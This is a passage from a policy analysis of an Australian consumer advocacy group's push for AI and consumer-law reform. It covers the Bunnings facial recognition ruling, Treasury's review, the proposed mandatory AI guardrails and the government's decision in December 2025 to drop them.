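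CPRC used facial recognition in shops as an example. In 2022, CHOICE reported that Kmart, The Good Guys and the hardware chain Bunnings were using it, and the privacy regulator, the OAIC, investigated. CPRC wrote that the regime it proposed could have restricted some of these uses immediately.

The Bunnings system scanned everyone who entered the participating stores and compared their faces with a database of banned customers (Capital Brief, *Bunnings wins appeal over use of facial recognition tech*). A match alerted staff. In November 2024 the Privacy Commissioner decided that this had broken the Privacy Act. Bunnings appealed, and on 4 February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal overturned part of the decision (Klimt, Brown and Suzuki, 2026, *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology*).

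The tribunal held that Bunnings did not need its customers' consent because an exception applied, given the serious threats to staff and customers. According to National Law Review's *Mixed Blessings* (2026), the tribunal still faulted Bunnings for introducing the system without properly telling customers or carrying out a formal, documented risk assessment. OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision* confirms that the commissioner did not appeal.

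Lawyers and academics disagree about how far the ruling reaches. In *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*, Vladimirova feared it could lead to widespread scanning without consent in shops and other private spaces. Mallesons' *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner* interprets the ruling as depending heavily on the facts. Kmart is a useful comparison because it scanned shoppers to catch refund fraud, a less serious threat than violence. The commissioner ruled against Kmart in September 2025, before the tribunal decided the Bunnings appeal.

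For Bunnings, a complete pause looks hard to defend in hindsight. It would have removed a security measure that the tribunal later found the company could use without consent. A pause from mid-2022 until the tribunal's ruling would have lasted about three and a half years, which is too long to call temporary. It would also have come too late to prevent the scanning in dispute, which took place between November 2018 and November 2021.

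A conditional order would have been easier to justify. The regulator could have told Bunnings to put up clear notices and complete a risk assessment before scanning anyone else. The tribunal confirmed failures in both areas, and Bunnings could have fixed them without years of argument about consent. The case for a full pause was stronger at Kmart, where the system served mainly to protect the company's money.

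CPRC's proposal needed a clearer threshold because it would have let the regulator act against any system with "the potential to cause consumer harm", and almost any use of personal data has that potential. The power in financial regulation that CPRC used as its model requires significant detriment. A time limit and a right to a quick appeal would also reduce the harm from a mistaken order. Parliament has not enacted the regime.

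### Treasury's review of AI and consumer law

CPRC argued for these reforms again in the Treasury's review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law. Treasury (2024) took submissions in October and November on how the law's principles, remedies and liability rules applied to AI. CPRC signed the joint submission led by CHOICE, dated 19 November. The submission's ten recommendations included the safety provision, guarantee penalties and digital ombudsman. It also recommended guarantees written for software and an ACCC study of the AI market.

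The six groups repeated CPRC's argument about old gaps in the law, adding that AI systems are unusually autonomous, opaque and easy to scale. They cited CHOICE's January 2024 survey of 1,058 households, in which 78% agreed that businesses should have to make sure an AI system is fair and safe before releasing it. As with CPRC's own surveys, the question mentioned no drawbacks, so high agreement is unsurprising. The groups also favoured a rule like one then under discussion in the European Union. Under this rule, if an AI company had failed in its duty of care, a court would presume that its system caused the damage unless the company proved otherwise.

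The finance industry body AFIA argued that the existing provisions on transparency and fairness were enough, and that governments should monitor them without adding AI-specific amendments. This didn't really address the consumer groups' main requests, which were for general rules.

The Treasury's final report found existing law broadly adequate but suggested small changes to the definitions of "goods" and "manufacturer" to make clear that they cover digital products. It found no need for new ACCC powers and no current need for a safety standard for AI goods. It also rejected the presumption about causation, for lack of evidence that Australia needed it.

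A manufacturer can escape liability for a dangerous product by showing that the defect did not exist when it supplied the product. This defence makes sense for products like kettles that don't change after sale, but the maker of a smart fridge can introduce a defect through an update two years later. The Treasury thought the defence might need amending where the manufacturer keeps some control after the sale.

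The report is less convincing where it compares countries. It found that Australians had similar or better protection than consumers in Britain, and called British product safety law "substantially similar". But it also described a general safety duty on British producers and distributors, backed by criminal sanctions, that has no equivalent in Australia. None of its six findings concerns a general safety provision. The Treasury also relied on reform that had not happened yet, expecting planned penalties relating to consumer guarantees to encourage businesses to settle complaints without a tribunal.

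The government promised to consult the states and territories on a "handful of minor changes" and to make them "when appropriate" (Treasury Ministers, *Review confirms consumer law protects Australians in the age of artificial intelligence*, 2025).

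## AI-specific rules and the mandatory guardrails

CPRC also wanted some rules that would apply only to AI. The federal government proposed binding rules covering many of the same issues in September 2024, then abandoned them in December 2025.

### What CPRC asked for

CPRC wanted AI systems to be labelled, and also scrutinised before customers used them. A business would first complete an impact assessment, and a regulator would examine the system for possible harm to consumers. The business would then reassess the system regularly, because AI systems change over time. Customers would learn at the point of use that AI had shaped what they were seeing or being offered. Businesses would also report publicly on how they tested their AI, what data they used and how the results compared with their expectations.

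A label alone would do little for the renter whose application goes through a scoring tool. CPRC accepted this, noting that notification is practical only where people have a meaningful choice. The earlier checks could help her more. For example, a regulator might find that the tool marked down recent migrants because they had no Australian rental history, something no single applicant could discover.

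CPRC supported a risk-based approach if a regulator confirmed each business's rating of its own system and could change the rating later. It rejected self-regulation, writing that businesses could not "act as both player and referee". The government had asked whether the rules should bind developers, who build AI systems, or deployers, who use them to provide products and services. CPRC didn't answer that question, which matters because a deployer, such as a letting agent that buys a scoring tool, usually can't inspect the data behind it.

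CPRC's last request was for regulatory sandboxes, in which businesses test new products on a small scale under supervision. Sandboxes often relax some rules during the trial, so the request was somewhat at odds with CPRC's complaint that the rules were already too weak. CPRC valued them mainly as a way to find problems before a wide release.

### From the interim response to the ten guardrails

The Australian Government published its interim response on 17 January 2024. Besides receiving submissions, it had heard from 345 people at virtual town halls and more than 200 at roundtables, according to its summary. The government concluded that existing laws did not adequately prevent AI harms, and promised to consult on mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings. Its more modest immediate steps were a voluntary safety standard, talks with industry about voluntary labelling, and a temporary expert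 group.

DISR set out the guardrails in September 2024 in its proposals paper. Organisations that developed or deployed high-risk AI would have to:

1. publish an accountability process, including who is responsible for compliance
2. identify and reduce risks
3. protect their systems and check the quality and origin of their data
4. test systems before release and monitor them afterwards
5. make sure that people can oversee a system and intervene
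6. tell people when AI helps to decide something about them, when they are dealing with AI and when AI has generated content
7. give affected people a way to challenge the use or outcomes of AI
8. share information about data, models and risks with other organisations in the supply chain
9. keep records that let outsiders check compliance
10. assess and certify their compliance before release, and again periodically.

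Whether a use was high-risk would depend on how severe and widespread its effects could be on people's rights, health, safety and legal position, on groups, and on society as a whole. Software that decides whether somebody is suitable for a job would be high-risk, for example, but software that fills in payroll forms probably would not. DISR also proposed to cover all general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, because nobody can foresee everything people will do with them.

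The rental scoring tool would very probably have been high-risk, since DISR specifically mentioned access to housing. The developer would have had to test it for bias, and the agent would have had to tell applicants about it and handle their complaints. These requirements would have gone much further than the new duty to describe automated decisions in a privacy policy.

The supermarket that charges some poorer shoppers more is a harder case. An extra $8 on a basket of groceries may not affect anybody severely. But DISR also wanted to consider how many people a harm affected, so a large chain's pricing tool might have qualified. If it did not, the shoppers would have had to rely on general law.

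The table below compares CPRC's requests with the two government documents. "Partial" means the government only promised to consider the measure, or proposed a narrower version.

| CPRC's request, July 2023 | Interim response, January 2024 | Proposals paper, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and notice to consumers | Partial: would consider | Partial: guardrail 6, for high-risk and general-purpose AI |
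| Regulator's scrutiny before release | Partial: would consider independent testing | Partial: guardrails 4 and 10, but developers might assess themselves |
| Regular checks during use | Partial: would consider audits | Match: guardrails 4 and 10 |
| Public reporting on testing and data | Partial: would consider | Partial: mostly shared with other businesses and authorities |
| Risk ratings checked by a regulator | Absent: noted concerns about self-assessment | Absent: organisations would apply the risk principles themselves |
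| Binding rules | Partial: would consider | Match: for high-risk and general-purpose AI |
| Regulatory sandboxes | Absent: noted requests for them | Absent |

The lack of a check on risk ratings was a serious weakness. Authorities could have demanded records under guardrail 9, but only for systems that the guardrails covered. An agent who decided that a scoring tool merely helped staff, and was therefore low-risk, would have had no duty to keep the records that might prove that rating wrong. DISR raised the possibility of a fixed list of high-risk uses, as in the EU, which would have left less to the agent's judgement.

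### Three ways to make the guardrails law

DISR offered three legislative options and did not formally choose between them:

- **Option 1, existing laws:** The government would add the guardrails to existing laws, one area at a time.
- **Option 2, a framework Act:** Parliament would define high-risk AI and the guardrails in one statute. The guardrails would bind nobody until other laws referred to them.
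- **Option 3, an AI Act:** Parliament would pass a statute with its own enforceable duties and an independent regulator. It could exempt areas that already had equivalent rules, such as medical devices.

Under option 1, the renter might have waited years while officials worked through privacy, consumer and tenancy law, and she might have got different rights under each. A framework Act would have made the definitions consistent, but she would still have depended on those other laws and on the powers of existing regulators. Many of those laws cover businesses that use AI but not its developers. An AI Act would have covered both the agent and the developer.

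Option 3 also had drawbacks, because a new regulator takes time and money to set up and its rules could duplicate existing ones. DISR thought good drafting could limit the duplication, and that only this option would provide consistent enforcement across the economy.

### Agreement without proof of influence

CPRC and the Australian Government agreed on much by September 2024, but there is little evidence that CPRC caused the agreement. They agreed most clearly that voluntary commitments were not enough, which the government reported in January 2024 as the broad view of submissions. The government also reported submitters' concern that businesses would underestimate risk if they assessed themselves, but did not adopt it as a finding.

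CPRC had made both points, but many others made similar arguments, and the government would almost certainly have heard the same message without CPRC's submission. Electronic Frontiers Australia (2023), a digital rights group, asked the government to mandate responsible AI through regulation instead of voluntary principles. CHOICE wanted an AI statute. In *No ‘Responsible AI’ without transparency and accountability*, Guiao of the Australia Institute, a think tank, called for compulsory disclosure of the data sets used to train AI.

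Officials credited some submitters by name. *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government's Interim Response* (Campbell, 2024) reports that the government based a diagram of AI's life cycle on a submission from a university research centre, the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society. In the proposals paper, DISR cited 2023 submissions from the Australian Human Rights Commission, Women with Disabilities Australia and the Tech Council of Australia. It did not cite CPRC. Citations are an imperfect test of influence, because officials read more than they cite and can use a submitter's diagram without adopting its policies, but they provide some evidence for those groups that is missing for CPRC.

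DISR also acknowledged its main models, pointing to similar provisions in the EU's AI Act or in a Canadian bill for seven of the ten guardrails. Guardrail 7, on challenging AI decisions, is closest to CPRC's interest in redress, and DISR named no foreign model for it. But the government's 2019 ethics principles already called for a process to challenge the "use or outcomes" of an AI system, so the wording is older than CPRC's submission.

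CPRC warned of "regulatory arbitrage", and DISR used the same term a year later, but this is weak evidence that CPRC influenced DISR. The term is common in policy writing, and they used it to make different points. CPRC feared that AI-only rules would create loopholes, while DISR praised a framework Act for closing them.

The government does not appear to have adopted any unusual request from CPRC, which would have been better evidence of CPRC's influence. The government set aside $4.2 million in the 2024–25 budget to clarify and strengthen existing laws affected by AI, including consumer law. This suited CPRC's priorities, but industry groups had also asked the government to work through existing law. CPRC probably slightly strengthened a consensus that would have formed without it.

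CPRC's influence on other advocates is easier to show. Digital Rights Watch's *Submission Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law 2024* (2024) supported a ban on unfair trading and referred the Treasury to CPRC and CHOICE for the detailed case. But the referral concerned general consumer law and came after DISR had published the guardrails.

### CPRC's reply in October 2024

The Consumer Policy Research Centre (CPRC) called the guardrails and the proposed AI Act "steps in the right direction", but it did not choose option 3 outright. If the government went ahead with an AI Act, CPRC wanted it to pursue the general reforms urgently at the same time. It argued that the EU and Canadian AI laws complemented stronger rules on privacy, unfair practices and product safety. The comparison is sound for the EU, but Canada's AI law was still a bill, and it lapsed in January 2025.

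CPRC's most useful suggestion was that guardrail 7 should provide "clear and simple" processes for people to seek redress as well as challenge a decision. It also wanted an external body to hear disputes. DISR had already proposed that organisations handle complaints, assign a person to intervene and give people enough information to make a challenge meaningful, but it had not required compensation. If a renter persuaded the agent that her score was wrong, but only after somebody else had moved into the flat, she might therefore have received no compensation.

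CPRC also asked the government to treat bad information from chatbots as a risk to health and safety. It relied on an experiment by Consumers International, a global federation of consumer groups, whose members put set questions to several chatbots and judged the answers. They found biased or invented answers on every platform. Only about half the answers cited sources, and 85% of the participating organisations said they would always check the answers elsewhere.

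One question was which medicine and dose to give a two-year-old with a fever. Many of the chatbots gave medical advice after warning people not to rely on them for it. CPRC criticised Google's Gemini for suggesting a poisons centre. It also criticised a service called You for naming medicine brands, which CPRC thought could amount to advertising. Neither criticism is very strong, because poisons centres do take calls about medicine doses and a brand name can help a parent recognise a product.

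The experiment shows that chatbots made mistakes on questions that matter to consumers. It can't show how often people were harmed, and it tested models that are now more than two years old. DISR had already proposed to cover all general-purpose models, so most of these chatbots' developers would have been subject to the guardrails anyway. CPRC's change would have mattered more for a business that built its own advice service on another company's model.

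On enforcement, CPRC argued that large companies treat fines as a cost of doing business. Its evidence was a report that Meta had set aside €3 billion for privacy fines. That shows Meta expected to pay, but companies have to set aside money for likely penalties even when the penalties hurt. CPRC's proposed alternatives are more persuasive. A regulator could order a company to delete an algorithm built on unlawfully obtained data, or to compensate everybody affected. Either order would take away some of what the company had gained. CPRC, itself a consumer organisation, also wanted part of any fines to go to consumer organisations.

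### Why the government dropped the guardrails

In November 2024, a Senate committee recommended an AI Act for high-risk uses. But in an interim report in August 2025, the Productivity Commission recommended pausing the guardrails until the government had finished reviewing the gaps in existing law. It thought the government should first check whether current law covered a harm, then try a technology-neutral change, and write AI-specific rules only as a last resort. It was concerned that poorly designed rules would hold back a technology it expected to add about $116 billion to the economy over ten years.

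CPRC proposed a similar order of work, though the Commission expected the reviews to find far fewer gaps. DISR's examples partly support the Commission's view. Many came from overseas, including a biased hiring tool at Amazon and a wrongful arrest in the United States after a faulty facial match. Discrimination in hiring was also already illegal in Australia.

The Commission's approach is weaker on harms that people can't see, such as biased scoring of rental applications. Guardrails 4, 6 and 9 would have produced some of the evidence that a rejected applicant needs to use discrimination law. The approach also depends on reviews being broad enough, and the Treasury's review of consumer law was narrow.

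On 2 December 2025, the Australian Government announced in its *National AI Plan* that instead of mandating the guardrails, it would "continue to build on Australia's robust existing legal and regulatory frameworks" (quoted in IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*). There would be no standalone AI Act either, according to MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*. The law firm thought the light-touch approach seemed designed to speed up investment and innovation.

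Fifteen months earlier, the government had called the regulatory system "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. Legal reform in the meantime can't explain the change of view, because neither the unfair trading ban nor the penalties for refusing remedies had become law. The government chose to rely on general law, as CPRC had wanted, but did so before making most of the reforms that CPRC considered essential.

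The remaining measures relied mostly on encouragement. In its response to the Senate committee, the Australian Government said it was promoting responsible practices and compliance with relevant laws. A new AI Safety Institute would monitor and test AI and share information about the risks. This could help regulators spot dangerous systems, but it would not give renters any new right to challenge their scores.

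The consumer advocacy group CHOICE welcomed the move towards mandatory guardrails in its 2024 reply to DISR, and warned that Australia could fall behind other countries if it didn't establish them quickly. After the government dropped them, the AI researcher Toby Walsh warned that young people risked being "sacrificed for the profits of big tech", according to Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*. They added that the government had also scrapped its plan for a body of AI experts to advise it, and that the safety institute was still recruiting staff in March 2026.
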